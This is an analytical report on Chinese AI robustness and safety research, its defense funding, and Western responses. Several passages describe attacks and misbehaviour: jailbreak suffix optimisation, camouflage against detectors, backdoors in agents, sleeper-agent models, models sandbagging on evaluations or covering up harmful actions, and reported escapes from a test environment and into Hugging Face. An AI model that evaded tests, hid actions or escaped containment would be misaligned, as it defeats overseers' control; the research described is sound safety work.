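Critics can object that research on trustworthy autonomy removes one of the main reasons not to field autonomous weapons. Soldiers avoid machines they distrust, as Chinese military authors have noted, so a more dependable weapon will probably be used more. It can then make more mistakes in total, even if its error rate falls sharply. A weapon that hits the wrong target in 4% of 100 strikes makes four mistakes, but if the rate drops to 1% and the army orders 600 strikes, it makes six.

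Supporters of this research reply that armies will field these weapons anyway, and that unreliable ones would kill more civilians and could start a war by accident. This argument is strongest when an army has already committed to deployment, because withholding the research would then leave it with just as many weapons and less control over them. It is weaker when commanders are waiting for the technology to improve. The PLA probably fits both cases in part, since its writers complain that they can't trust the systems while its buyers order prototypes.

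The objection also applies to some of this research more than the rest. Better recall signals, and monitors that stop a drone at a boundary, mostly give people more power to limit a weapon. Training a swarm to operate on its own after it loses contact lets an army use the weapon where no person can intervene. Jam-resistant radio could have either effect, because the same link that carries a commander's order to stop also lets drones coordinate an attack deeper in enemy territory.

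## Does defense money explain the emphasis on security?

Whether Chinese AI safety research emphasizes security over alignment depends on which papers one counts. It is therefore hard to conclude that defense money pushed the research in that direction, even though a defense company has asked for research on attacks against AI models and Chinese scientists publish a lot of it.

### Is there an emphasis to explain?

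The most detailed counts come from Concordia AI, which tracks Chinese research on the safety of frontier models, the most advanced AI systems. According to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026), Concordia counted 57 papers in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025, and identified 28 key research groups, 20 of them at universities. In early 2024 Concordia had found a six-month average of nearly 15 papers a month. Output had therefore almost quadrupled in two years, though the comparison is only approximate because the 2026 figure covers a single month.

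These totals do not separate security from alignment. The earlier 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* sorted the papers by topic into alignment, robustness, monitoring and "systemic safety", which includes watermarks and the misuse of AI in science. Alignment was the most common topic. Concordia called the work on robustness strong, but on this evidence Chinese researchers who studied frontier models did not favor security over alignment.

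Concordia's alignment category is broad, however. It includes early work on supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors, but also methods for making a chatbot forget unwanted material or follow a set of guidelines. Companies have commercial reasons to pay for much of this work, since they want to control what their chatbots say.

More recent topics also go beyond security. In 2024 Concordia AI found little research on interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside a model. By spring 2026, *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*, an issue of its newsletter, featured papers on interpretability and on the security of AI agents. That fall, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* covered a warning from China's AI regulator about loss of control. It also covered DeepSeek's efforts against reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score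 without doing what its developers wanted.

The 2024 report's scope affects this result, because leaving out smaller models, autonomous weapons and most of AI security excludes nearly all the research on camouflage, radar and object detectors. Suppose a country produces 100 papers on frontier models, of which 40 are about alignment and 25 about robustness, and 150 papers on smaller models, of which 5 are about alignment and 100 about robustness. Alignment leads by 40% to 25% among the frontier-model papers, but robustness leads by 50% to 18% among all 250. This could happen in any country, so a wider count can reveal a Chinese emphasis only if it covers other countries' papers in the same way.

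The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project of Georgetown's CSET, offers a wider comparison. Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety* counts English-language articles from 2019 to 2024:

| Country | Articles | Share of world total | Growth, 2019–2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% |

If the growth figures describe annual output, China's output nearly tripled relative to America's. But Emerging Technology Observatory's *Still a drop in the bucket* found that Chinese authors tended to be less prominent in AI safety than in AI research as a whole. Neither result shows how China divides its effort between robustness and alignment. Restricting the data to English also excludes many of the Chinese-language journals where military authors publish.

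*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022) uses categories that suit the question better: robustness, interpretability and reward learning. CSET describes reward learning as work that reduces the gap between intended and observed outcomes, which makes it the closest of the three to alignment. If China's share of the world's robustness papers were much larger than its share of reward-learning papers, its emphasis on robustness would need explaining. However, reward learning is only part of alignment, and the categories predate most research on chatbots.

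The emphasis on security is clearest outside the research literature. Concordia found in 2024 that several influential industry associations had set up projects or committees on AI safety and security, which dealt mainly with content and data security. An emphasis on security in research papers is plausible once work on smaller models is included, but nobody has measured its size reliably.

### What defense money would leave behind

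If defense money caused an emphasis on security, a research group's defense-funded papers should deal with robustness more often than its civilian-funded papers do. New research topics should also resemble those in defense calls for proposals, and the research should increase after the defense programs begin.

The first comparison is harder than it looks, because professors apply for grants in subjects they already study. A group may have more robustness papers under its defense grant simply because it credits that grant on the papers that fit it. A better test would compare each group before and after its first defense grant, and then compare the change with that of similar groups that never had one:

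effect = (after − before, with a grant) − (after − before, without one).

Suppose the share of papers on robustness rises from 20% to 50% in groups that win defense grants, and from 20% to 45% in similar groups without them. The grants would then account for about 5 percentage points of the increase, and the rest would have happened anyway. None of the studies described here makes this comparison, and the errors in grant acknowledgments would make it difficult.

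The share of papers that credit defense money limits how much of the emphasis the grants could explain directly. Suppose that, of 1,000 safety papers, 400 concern robustness and 100 credit defense money. Even if all 100 were robustness papers that nobody would otherwise have written, removing them would leave 300 robustness papers out of 900, or 33% instead of 40%. The grants could explain most of a large emphasis only if they supported a large share of all the papers.

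Defense money's true share of the funding is unknown, but the identifiable sums are small. The two AI security topics in CETC's 2019 call were worth perhaps 5.2 million yuan over four years. Secret projects may receive far more, but papers that stay secret cannot add to the emphasis on security in published research.

Defense money could still have effects that a count of acknowledgments misses. A defense grant may pay to train students who later study adversarial examples with civilian money, or a paper may not acknowledge its defense grant. Comparing whole research groups before and after they receive defense money would capture some of these effects.

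### The same research on civilian grants

Two studies from Sun Yat-sen University in Guangzhou show that civilian programs pay for similar work. The first, *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors* (Huang, Gao and colleagues, 2019), describes patterns that hide people and cars from detectors. An earlier approach computed a pattern for one specific object, such as a stop sign. Huang and colleagues wanted a pattern that would work for any person, so they optimized it over images of 200 people and simulated how fabric bends and stretches.

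Volunteers wore the patterns while walking toward a camera and changing posture. The detector recognized them as people in 865 of 3,693 video frames, or 23%. The patterns worked less well in dim light, at a distance, or when movement blurred them. The group also put patterns on two real cars, leaving the windows, lights and tires uncovered. The detector recognized the patterned cars in 29 of 120 photographs (24%) and the plain cars in every photograph.

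The paper lists funding only from the National Key Research and Development Program, the NSFC and a fund for central universities, and gives video surveillance as the reason for focusing on people. The work still looks like military research, since the group compared its patterns with army camouflage clothing in simulated scenes. The test on real cars came two years before AMS scientists tried their camouflage on a toy car.

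The second study, *Adversarially-Aware Robust Object Detector* (Dong, Wei and Lin, 2022), is about defending detectors against attacks. It addresses the problem that adversarial training makes a detector much worse on ordinary images. (This is Ziyi Dong, not the Yinpeng Dong whose Tsinghua research appears earlier.) A standard detector scored 77.5 out of 100 on clean images but only 1.8 under one attack. An earlier defense helped under attack but reduced the clean score to 48.0. Dong, Wei and Lin found that learning from attacked images tended to undo what the detector had learned from clean ones, and vice versa. They therefore added a small network that estimates whether an image has been altered and adjusts the detector's filters accordingly. One version scored 75.4 on clean images and 41.5 under attack.

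Li and colleagues at Tsinghua report the same score, 41.5, for a defense they later broke with a stronger attack, so it is probably the same defense. If so, much of the reported robustness was not real.

The funding line lists a National Key program grant and three NSFC grants. The number of one NSFC grant, U21A20470, follows the usual pattern for a regional joint fund, so the funding appears to be civilian.

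The Tsinghua papers on attacking and protecting detectors credit a grant that may have come partly from CETC. Civilian money paid for research on both topics at Sun Yat-sen, so defense money was not necessary for this kind of work, though it may have increased the amount. Two papers are too few to tell, especially without any defense-funded papers from the same groups to compare them with.

Even military scientists have done such work on civilian grants, as the AMS camouflage study and NUDT's radar study show. This weakens the case that defense money drives the research, but doesn't count against military interest as a motive.

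Civilian funders have their own interest in robustness. NSFC's *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025) lists "poor robustness" among the basic scientific problems of deep learning. The NSFC planned to fund about 24 projects that year, with roughly 48 to 60 million yuan for direct costs. But none of the guide's research directions is about adversarial attacks, and the only one that mentions robustness is about the grids used in engineering simulations. The guide is also too recent to explain research from 2019 or 2022.

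### Topics and timing

Research directed by defense funding calls would probably feature radar, sonar and drones more than photographs of pedestrians. NUDT's study of fake radar reflectors fits this pattern well, but most of the open research from civilian universities doesn't. In the 2021 slides, Liu summarizes ten well-known physical attacks, some Chinese and some foreign. Three concern self-driving cars, two face recognition, two object recognition, two surveillance and one automatic checkout. Liu's own group also tested adversarial patches against the Taobao and JD shopping apps.

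A public lecture would probably leave out military applications, and researchers use photographs partly because they are easy to obtain. A better test would focus on CETC's call for attacks and defenses, which covered signal processing as well as images. If the call changed what researchers studied, adversarial research on radio signals should have grown faster in China after 2020 than in countries without such a program.

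The timing counts against the strongest version of the defense explanation. Researchers described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013, and Goodfellow's fast attack followed in 2014. Five of the nine digital attacks in Liu's summary date from 2017. Yinpeng Dong and five colleagues published a defense against adversarial attacks at a major computer vision conference in 2018. CETC issued its call in March 2019, for projects that could not start until January 2020. Huang and colleagues had released their camouflage study before then, by the end of 2019. The CETC grant program cannot have drawn Dong into the field, although it may have helped Dong's colleagues stay in it.

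The military's 2018 equipment pre-research list included no request for work on adversarial examples, though it would have been a natural place for one if the military had already been steering civilian laboratories toward the topic. An earlier defense grant could still have started some of this research, since the military's funding calls are only partly public.

### Other reasons to study attacks

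A worldwide fashion for studying adversarial examples explains the timing better than defense money does. Adversarial examples were new and surprising, the test images were free, and a researcher could demonstrate an attack on an ordinary computer. Chinese computer scientists publish at the same conferences as everyone else and had the same reasons to join in. But the fashion would explain why China favored security more than other countries did only if it influenced Chinese researchers more, for example because more of them worked on computer vision, where it began.

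Some researchers also came from computer security, where finding an attack is a normal contribution. Two of the Sun Yat-sen camouflage researchers belong to a provincial laboratory for information security, and Concordia's 2024 list of key safety groups includes an AI security laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. This background doesn't account for everyone. Liu's stated research interests include visual search and making neural networks more efficient, as well as adversarial attacks.

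State rules on content give AI companies another motive to study robustness. Their chatbots must refuse to discuss banned subjects, but a cleverly worded request, known as a jailbreak, can get around the refusal. Research on resisting jailbreaks therefore also helps companies comply with censorship. This probably explains part of the work on language models since 2023, but it doesn't explain earlier work such as the 2019 research on hiding a car from a camera.

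Translating *anquan* as "security" can also make the emphasis look larger than it is. This affects translated policies and grant titles much more than counts of English-language papers, whose authors chose their own technical terms.

China may also have too few funders for alignment research. EconoTimes cites an essay by Nick Corvino, who argues that independent safety researchers in China have "basically no money" because philanthropy is limited and full-time jobs are rare. Chinese charities and donors gave 14.6 billion yuan to scientific research in 2023, less than a tenth of all charitable donations, and the figures do not show how much, if any, went to AI safety. A foreign nonprofit must register an office in China or work through a Chinese partner. Researchers therefore depend mostly on universities, companies and the state.

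This could hold back alignment research that no company or ministry needs, even if no defense official chooses security over alignment. However, Concordia found that alignment was the most common frontier topic, which suggests the shortage affects independent researchers more than the field as a whole.

### The American comparison

The United States also used defense money for this research. In 2019, DARPA started Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) to develop defenses against attacks on machine learning. American alignment research still grew during those years, much of it at AI companies and at nonprofits with philanthropic support. The Emerging Technology Observatory's figures cannot measure that growth because they combine alignment with other safety research, but they do show how varied the American institutions are. The three largest producers of AI safety articles in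 its data were Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford.

So a defense program for robustness does not by itself displace alignment research. It could still do so in China, where fewer outside funders could support that research. A professor has a limited number of students, and a four-year grant for protecting drones may occupy several who would otherwise have studied something else.

GARD may also have influenced China directly. Liu's slides list it under "Trend in the World", along with American and European frameworks for trustworthy AI, shortly before a slide on China's national strategy of "secure, controllable, and reliable AI". Liu doesn't call GARD a reason for China to act, but the order suggests that foreign programs helped justify Chinese research. If so, an American defense program could have encouraged work on robustness even in Chinese laboratories that never received money from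 the PLA.

### How much can defense money explain?

Defense money probably increased the amount of robustness research and turned some of it toward military problems. It is unlikely to be the main reason civilian laboratories took up the subject, because the field was already popular and civilian programs paid for similar work. There is too little evidence to estimate the size of the effect. This judgment could change with a good study of research groups before and after they received defense money, or with proof that defense bodies paid for a large share of the early Chinese papers.

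Such a study would also have to account for demand from China's leaders for secure and controllable AI, which influences both military and civilian funders. Because of that demand, robustness research might increase alongside defense grants even if the grants had no effect on it, and civilian programs might keep funding much of it if the defense grants stopped.

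## Does defense-funded robustness research prepare people to align frontier models?

Robustness research has given Chinese scientists useful skills for keeping people from hijacking or misusing frontier models, but much less practice at making sure the models have the aims their developers intended. Well-known researchers at Tsinghua and Beihang have moved from attacking image classifiers to working on the safety of chatbots and agents. But researchers abroad made the same move without Chinese defense money, so the grants may have made little difference.

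### From altered pictures to altered prompts

Attacks on images adjust each pixel a little, but nobody can change a word by 1%. In 2023 Andy Zou of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues found a way around this in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They added a string of text s to a forbidden request x, and looked for the string that made the model most likely to begin its answer by agreeing:

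max over s of log Pr("Sure, here is" | x + s).

The attacker uses the gradient to find promising replacements for each piece of the string, tries a batch of them, keeps the best and repeats. Zou and colleagues computed strings on open models and tried them on commercial chatbots whose weights they didn't have. The strings often worked on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 but rarely on Anthropic's Claude 2. Yinpeng Dong had improved this substitute method for images, where it also works less well when the target is unlike the substitute.

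Some defenses have also been adapted for language models. *Artificial Intelligence Resilience* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese review of how AI systems withstand attacks and failures, describes several. One of them, SmoothLLM, relies on the fact that attack strings often stop working when they are slightly changed. It makes several copies of a prompt, alters each at random, and goes with the majority of the model's responses. If an attack has a 30% chance of working on each altered copy, it wins the majority of 11 copies only about 8% of the time. But a jailbreak in ordinary language, such as a made-up story, might have a 70% chance on each copy, and would then win about 92% of the time. So SmoothLLM works best against fragile attack strings, which are the attacks most similar to altered images.

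Adversarial training carried over more directly. Developers collect jailbreaks, train the model to refuse them, look for new ones and repeat. The old trade-off remains, because a model trained this way may also refuse harmless requests. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* describes two attempts from early 2025 to avoid this. Researchers mainly from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Shanghai AI Lab trained models to keep their internal representations of harmful and harmless conversations clearly separate. A team at Xi'an Jiaotong University found components of image-and-text models that respond to unsafe prompts and used them to detect such prompts, which cut the success rate of attacks from 80% to under 5%.

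Results like that don't always last. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere published *The Attacker Moves Second*. They tailored attacks to 12 defenses for language models and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The Tsinghua team that broke a "robust" object detector had done much the same with images. The most valuable habit robustness researchers bring to alignment may be attacking a defense seriously before trusting it.

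Backdoor research looks closest to alignment, because a model with hidden aims, like a backdoored one, could behave well in tests and badly when some condition is met. NUDT's 2026 method for reconstructing triggers worked fairly well, but on a small classifier with a short list of possible labels. Anthropic researchers studied a harder case in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), where some models wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted security holes when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training didn't remove the backdoors. Adversarial training taught some of the models to recognize the real trigger more accurately, so they passed the tests and still misbehaved when the trigger appeared.

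Formal verification, or proving that a system meets a specification, has carried over least to frontier models. For the linear tank-or-truck classifier, the proof is simple arithmetic, because anyone with the weights can calculate the most that an attack can lower the score. For a deep network, a program has to calculate such limits layer by layer, and in very large models they usually become too loose to be useful. Chatbots are also hard to verify because nobody has a formula for "harmful answer". The resilience review describes a method that makes a language model's output follow preset logical rules, but Li and colleagues consider research on verifiable reasoning to be at an early stage.

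### Careers at Tsinghua and Beihang

Dong finished the thesis in December 2021 under Jun Zhu's supervision. All its main contributions concern images. One chapter presents an attack on face recognition that works when the attacker sees only the system's final answers, and includes a test against a commercial product.

Less than two years later, Dong, Zhu and colleagues published *How Robust is Google's Bard to Adversarial Image Attacks?* (2023). They used substitute models to alter pictures, then showed the pictures to chatbots. Google's Bard described them wrongly 22% of the time, Microsoft's Bing Chat 26% and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 86%. In 2024 they helped build MultiTrust, a benchmark that tests image-and-text models for truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness and privacy.

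Their 2025 paper *STAIR* describes training a language model to reason step by step about whether a request is dangerous before answering it. A search procedure generated many such chains of reasoning, and the team trained the model to prefer the better ones. They present the method as safety alignment, and it is very different from adding noise to photographs. The group has also kept its old subject. Tsinghua University's *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses (for Deep Learning)* (2026), a project page dated June 2026, still lists it, although a web page is weak evidence of how much work on it continues.

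Xianglong Liu and Aishan Liu, colleagues at Beihang, took a similar path. In 2019 they published a way of generating adversarial patches that look less out of place, and in 2020 an attack on automatic checkout. By 2024 they were working on robots and vehicles controlled through language models. In *Compromising Embodied Agents with Contextual Backdoor Attacks* (2024), they and their co-authors added a few poisoned examples to the material that guides a language model as it writes a control program. The program looks correct but misbehaves when the robot meets a particular trigger in its surroundings. In March 2025 they took part in a safety evaluation of DeepSeek's models, in Chinese and English. That June they released AGENTSAFE, a benchmark that tests whether robots controlled through language models carry out dangerous instructions.

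So researchers do carry these skills into their later work, but most of that work still assumes that someone is trying to misuse the model or asking it for something harmful. *STAIR* comes closest to alignment, but it too deals mainly with dangerous requests, not with a model that has bad aims of its own.

It is also unclear how much defense money contributed to either move. Dong and Zhu's group acknowledged the joint-fund grant that may have come partly from CETC, and Beihang's defense ties are weak evidence about the two Lius. The field as a whole turned to chatbots once they became important. For example, Nicholas Carlini, an American who became known for breaking the defenses of image classifiers, co-authored both the 2023 and the 2025 attacks on language models. Four prominent careers are also a poor sample because they leave out students who went into other work, such as designing radars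 or working at a bank.

### Test platforms and standards

Robustness researchers also know how to measure failure. The robustness curves in Dong's thesis would also work for chatbots, with attack strength measured by the number of attempts. Reporting only a jailbreak's success rate per attempt can be badly misleading, because a jailbreak that works 2% of the time has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts.

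People trained in security will probably also influence alignment standards, since a cybersecurity committee, TC260, is writing them. Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls TC260 China's most influential AI standards body. In January 2025, TC260 drafted a plan for 24 current and future standards. According to Concordia AI, it intended to develop new ones on loss of control, alignment, agents and testing. A committee under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed in March with plans that covered interpretability and the safety of agents.

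However, a benchmark works only if the model behaves the same way in the test as elsewhere. An image classifier can't tell that it is being tested, but TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes models that recognize an evaluation and then perform worse on purpose or conceal what they have done. A robustness curve for such a model would accurately describe only its behavior in the laboratory.

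Security skills are more useful for building the test environment itself. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, a 2026 article in The Straits Times, reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute in August 2026. Keeping a model inside its test environment mostly means finding and closing software flaws, which the teams that built automated hacking systems at NUDT and elsewhere have practiced.

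### Robustly wrong answers

Adversarial training makes the loss L(θ, x + r, y) small, where y is the correct answer, so somebody has to know y. The correct answer is easy to know for a picture of a tank, but for a frontier model y is often a rating from a person or another model, and the rater can be wrong.

Suppose an officer who favors an attack from the north rates a planning assistant's answers. The officer gives "The northern road is mined" 4 points out of 10 and "the north looks promising" 8. If the developers use these ratings to train the assistant on a hundred rewordings of the question, it will learn to give the flattering answer to all hundred, which makes it more robust but leaves the officer worse off.

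In June 2026 the Chinese military's newspaper, *PLA Daily*, warned about "AI sycophancy", the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, as the South China Morning Post reported in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield* (Liu, 2026). The newspaper blamed training methods and human feedback rather than an enemy, and expected more miscalculations as the military brings generative AI into command, intelligence assessment and war games. Sycophancy is an alignment failure, so the military has a reason to care about alignment, but the coverage mentions no research program.

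*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Singapore AISI, 2026) has separate headings for "defining the system's purpose" and checking that it "works as specified". Robustness research gives people a lot of practice at checking systems but little at defining their purpose.

Some tasks have no reliable grader because the model has more knowledge than the people who supervise it. Concordia AI reports that two Chinese teams worked on this problem in early 2025. Researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the social media company Xiaohongshu had people judge critiques of an answer, and critiques of those critiques. This was often easier and more accurate than judging the answer itself, though current models had difficulty critiquing their own work in this way. Researchers at Alibaba had two strong models debate each other so that a weaker model could learn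 to supervise them better.

A third paper, *Nuclear Deployed* (2025), tested 12 models in 14,400 simulated runs of high-stakes decisions in situations such as war. Without any malicious prompt, many of the models chose harmful actions and then tried to cover them up. Models that reasoned better were often riskier. One of the paper's senior authors works at Tsinghua in Andrew Yao's Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences, not in Zhu's group. These examples show that people can enter alignment by routes other than robustness research, but they don't prove that robustness groups avoid it, because the newsletter covers only selected papers.

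TC260 lists weak robustness, attacks through malicious inputs, and behavior that departs from expectations as separate risks. The last includes taking permissions or resources without authorization, deceiving testers and refusing instructions. *Who's watching the machines?* (Yang, 2026), an article in the state-run magazine Beijing Review, also contrasts familiar worries such as malicious prompts with agents that take unauthorized actions on their own.

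Robustness researchers could reply that there is still an attacker, because the model itself can be one. Researchers in a field called AI control assume that a model may be trying to get around its safeguards, and they design monitors and limits that should hold anyway. This is the same min-max problem, with the model's strategy in place of the altered pixels, and people who think like attackers ought to be good at it. But the attacker in image research has to stay within the limit ε, while nobody can list everything a capable model might try. Control also only contains a model with bad aims, without correcting those aims.

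### The 2026 resilience review

The resilience review, published in a journal of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, is the best Chinese overview of how much has carried over. Its authors work mainly at Guangzhou University, and one of them, Fang Binxing, is best known for helping to design China's internet censorship system. They divide resilience into four abilities: staying accurate in changing conditions, resisting attack, recovering from damage, and adapting.

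The review concludes that the resilience of large models gets too little attention. Methods for testing and strengthening these models lag behind the models, especially for long reasoning and multi-turn conversations. Tests mostly use laboratory measures such as attack success rates and seldom imitate real failures. The review doesn't count papers or funding, so "too little" is the judgment of experts in the field, who may want more funding for it.

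Cost is one reason why older methods are hard to reuse. The review gives these ranges:

| Method | Extra training cost | Extra running cost | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 50% to 2,000% | None | −20% to −5% |
| Reconstructing a backdoor's trigger | 50% to 500% | 0% to 50% | −8% to 0% |
| Decoys that expose an attacker | 20% to 200% | 20% to 500% | −5% to 0% |

At the top of the first range, a $10 million training run would cost $210 million. Developers of large models avoid most of this extra cost by adding adversarial examples only in the final stages of training, but the protection may then be shallow. The review cites an attack that undoes a model's safety training by forcing the first words of its answer.

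Li and colleagues, who work on defenses themselves, write that defenses against malicious attacks do little about risks that arise within the model, such as hallucinations. This supports the case that robustness research does not prepare people for alignment. Their review also lists training on human feedback as another way to make a large model robust. Someone who learned the subject from this review would see alignment as a robustness technique and would read very little about models whose aims are wrong.

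The review recommends, among other things, mechanisms that let a model change its own structure and training objectives as conditions change, within safety and ethical limits. An engineer who wants a system to survive on its own might naturally ask for this. But TC260 warns that AI already shows signs of improving itself, and that its speed and direction might move beyond human control. The review acknowledges that there isn't enough research on making such self-improvement safe.

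The paper's funding line lists a project of the engineering academy, provincial programs and four NSFC grants. Two of the grant numbers start with U and fit the usual pattern of sector funds, so there may be a defense partner, but this is not confirmed.

### Access and secrecy

Military institutes may have trouble studying frontier models, but Chinese companies publish the weights of some strong models, and a PLA laboratory can download them like anyone else. These models are useful for security work. In July 2026, escaped OpenAI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face. The Straits Times reports that Hugging Face analyzed the intrusion with GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.AI. Restricted American models had been less useful for the job.

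To find where a model's bad goal came from, a researcher would look at its training data, reward signals and earlier versions, none of which come with a downloaded model. Repeating the training with one thing changed also takes a lot of computing power. Companies have all of this, and a military institute could get it by working with one, but none of the PLA papers described earlier shows such a partnership.

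Secrecy can also keep useful findings from frontier developers. A PLA laboratory might find that a planning model hides its mistakes whenever someone scores it, and trace this to how the model was rewarded. Engineers at DeepSeek or Moonshot would want to know, but the laboratory may not be allowed to tell them. Civilian professors with defense grants usually can publish, so this problem affects NUDT and AMS much more than Tsinghua and Beihang.

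### Has official concern brought in defense money?

Chinese officials became much more outspoken about loss of control in 2026, although the first version of TC260's framework, in 2024, already mentioned AI that might copy itself and seek power. In May 2026 regulators told developers of agents to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior. In July Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control", according to The Straits Times. Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, told AFP that recent incidents had moved AI up the government's list of priorities, but that Beijing still considers it "ultimately manageable through regulation" (Gulf News, *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks*).

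None of these statements announces defense funding for alignment research or a role in it for a military institute. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) names two organizations that helped draft the new framework, and both work on cyberspace policy. The others were unnamed research institutes and companies, so a defense institute could have been among them. China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes launched in February 2025, and its founding members were civilian universities, laboratories and think tanks. Concordia AI's list of them includes no PLA institution.

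The security ministries have shown more interest, though mostly in the threat from attackers. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article on six major risks from AI. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin 2026) reports that the first was a threat to political security, and that Chen named two American models as signs of a leap in hacking ability. A researcher at the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center, which outside analysts generally regard as part of Chen's ministry, had earlier drawn attention to the framework's passages on human control and value alignment. This was a comment on policy, not a research program, but it shows that people close to the intelligence service know the subject.

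The concern may be too recent to have affected the grants. The 2026 Ye Qisun guide contains nothing on alignment, but funders choose topics well before the application period, so a reaction to the summer's events would be more likely to appear in the 2027 guides.

### Evidence that would decide the question

The most useful evidence would be a list of everyone who finished a doctorate on adversarial examples or backdoors at Tsinghua, Beihang and NUDT since about 2018, with the job each person held three years later. If 15% of them worked on frontier model safety, compared with 14% of graduates from the same departments who studied other parts of machine learning, robustness training would have made almost no difference. A gap between 30% and 5% would be strong evidence that the training had an effect, though students who already cared about safety may have chosen robustness for that reason.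 To learn whether defense money mattered, researchers would also have to compare graduates whose groups had defense grants with graduates whose groups did not.

The graduates' next papers matter as much as where they go. A reader could sort these papers by whether the experiment includes an outside attacker. Papers on jailbreaks and poisoned data do include one, and would show that the graduates were still studying the same problem in a new kind of model. They would have moved on to alignment if they were publishing on reward hacking, deception, or how to supervise a model when its graders lack the knowledge to check its answers.

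If a technical report from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.AI cited a defense-funded paper as the source of a safety method, that would be direct evidence that the research gets used. In the grant guides, the terms to look for are *duiqi* (对齐), "alignment", and *shikong* (失控), "loss of control". A PLA paper on a model that deceives its testers, with no enemy in the experiment, would be even stronger evidence. If no such paper appears, it will be hard to tell whether the PLA isn't doing the research or isn't publishing it.

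## How have other governments responded, and what does the response change?

Western governments have focused on papers that their own scientists write with colleagues at Chinese military or defense-linked institutions. The United States has done the most. American investigators have counted such papers, and the government has lengthened its lists of suspect institutions and tightened the rules on grants. Few of the cases the investigators highlight involve AI security. The response affects the field mainly through rules that cover whole universities, and by giving Chinese laboratories a reason to reveal less about their work.

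### Counting joint papers

Stoff and colleagues used a narrow definition of a defense partner. They started with more than 200 Chinese laboratories known or suspected to do defense research, and searched a publication database for every version of each laboratory's name. They kept papers that also had an author at an American institution, dropped those with more than 15 authors, and checked each laboratory's official status. This left 1,793 papers involving 45 laboratories, and 313 of the papers credited American federal funding.

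*Fox in the Henhouse*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, looks more broadly at research funded by the Pentagon. The committee found more than 1,400 papers with Chinese partners, about 800 of them with defense entities, according to its press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025). The papers appeared between June 2023 and June 2025 and credited some 700 grants, according to The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*. The committee's companion study, *Containment Breach*, covers research supported by the Department of Energy.

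| Count | Chinese partners included | Period | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stoff and colleagues | 45 defense laboratories | January 2019 to July 2025 | 1,793 |
| Stoff's earlier testimony to Congress | Any institution tied to the military or defense research | January 2019 to January 2025 | About 27,000 |
| House committee, Pentagon funding | The "defense research and industrial base" | June 2023 to June 2025 | About 800 |
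| House committee, Energy Department support | The same | June 2023 to June 2025 | About 2,200 |
| Strider Technologies, a private intelligence company | Institutions affiliated with the PLA | 2024 | Nearly 2,500 |

Stoff's two counts cover almost the same years, but one is 15 times the other because it includes whole institutions. The House Select Committee on China also defines the defense base broadly, including the PLA, the Seven Sons, universities that SASTIND co-administers, state weapons companies, and the police and intelligence agencies. A medical paper from a co-administered university therefore counts the same as a radar paper from NUDT.

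Even the total given for a single report can vary. In *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, Moolenaar put the number of papers identified by *Fox in the Henhouse* at about 2,400, not 1,400. He did not explain the difference when he gave the figure.

In August 2026, the China Aerospace Studies Institute followed its directory of defense laboratories with a catalog of foreign contacts. The catalog lists 204 interactions involving American institutions, which can't be compared with the figures in the table because those are counts of papers.

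Bloomberg Government's *US Funded $1 Billion in Research With Chinese Labs, Report Says* (2026) describes the study by Stoff and colleagues as probably the first to put a dollar figure on such collaborations, $943.5 million. That figure is the total value of the grants that the 313 papers credit, not the cost of the joint work, and the money went to American institutions.

Nearly 72% of the total came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main American funder of basic science, and many of those grants support large centers shared by several universities. If a $20 million center produced 500 papers, ten of them with a Chinese defense laboratory, an equal share for each paper would put $400,000 into the joint work, but the method would count the whole $20 million. Stoff and colleagues avoided this problem in two cases. They excluded $247 billion in contracts for running Energy Department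 facilities because including it would be misleading, and a $69 million Air Force fellowship program because the one paper that credited it cited the whole program, not its authors' share. They also point out that their total omits grants with missing data and papers that don't acknowledge their funding, so it overcounts some funding and misses some.

### How much of this concerns AI?

About a third of the 1,793 papers came from three laboratories, which study powder metallurgy, the solidification of metals, and welding. Stoff and colleagues name AI among the sensitive fields, but the AI example they describe most fully is a system that simulates how large, complex materials behave, not work on robustness or autonomy. Researchers at Princeton, Berkeley, Peking University and a laboratory in China's nuclear weapons complex built it. The co-author from the weapons laboratory also studied how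 metals respond to shock, which is useful for designing weapons.

That paper credits the US Navy, the Energy Department and the NSF, along with Chinese funders and a gift to Princeton from iFlytek, a Chinese AI company. The US government had put iFlytek on an export blacklist in 2019 for supporting surveillance. Ten other Princeton papers credit the same gift.

Research on radar is closer to the PLA's interest in deceiving sensors. Stoff and colleagues found American-funded research on car radars that involved Chinese partners who were also working on ways to deceive and jam radar. Those methods could help an army fool a target recognizer, although jamming normally attacks the radar rather than the AI model that interprets its data.

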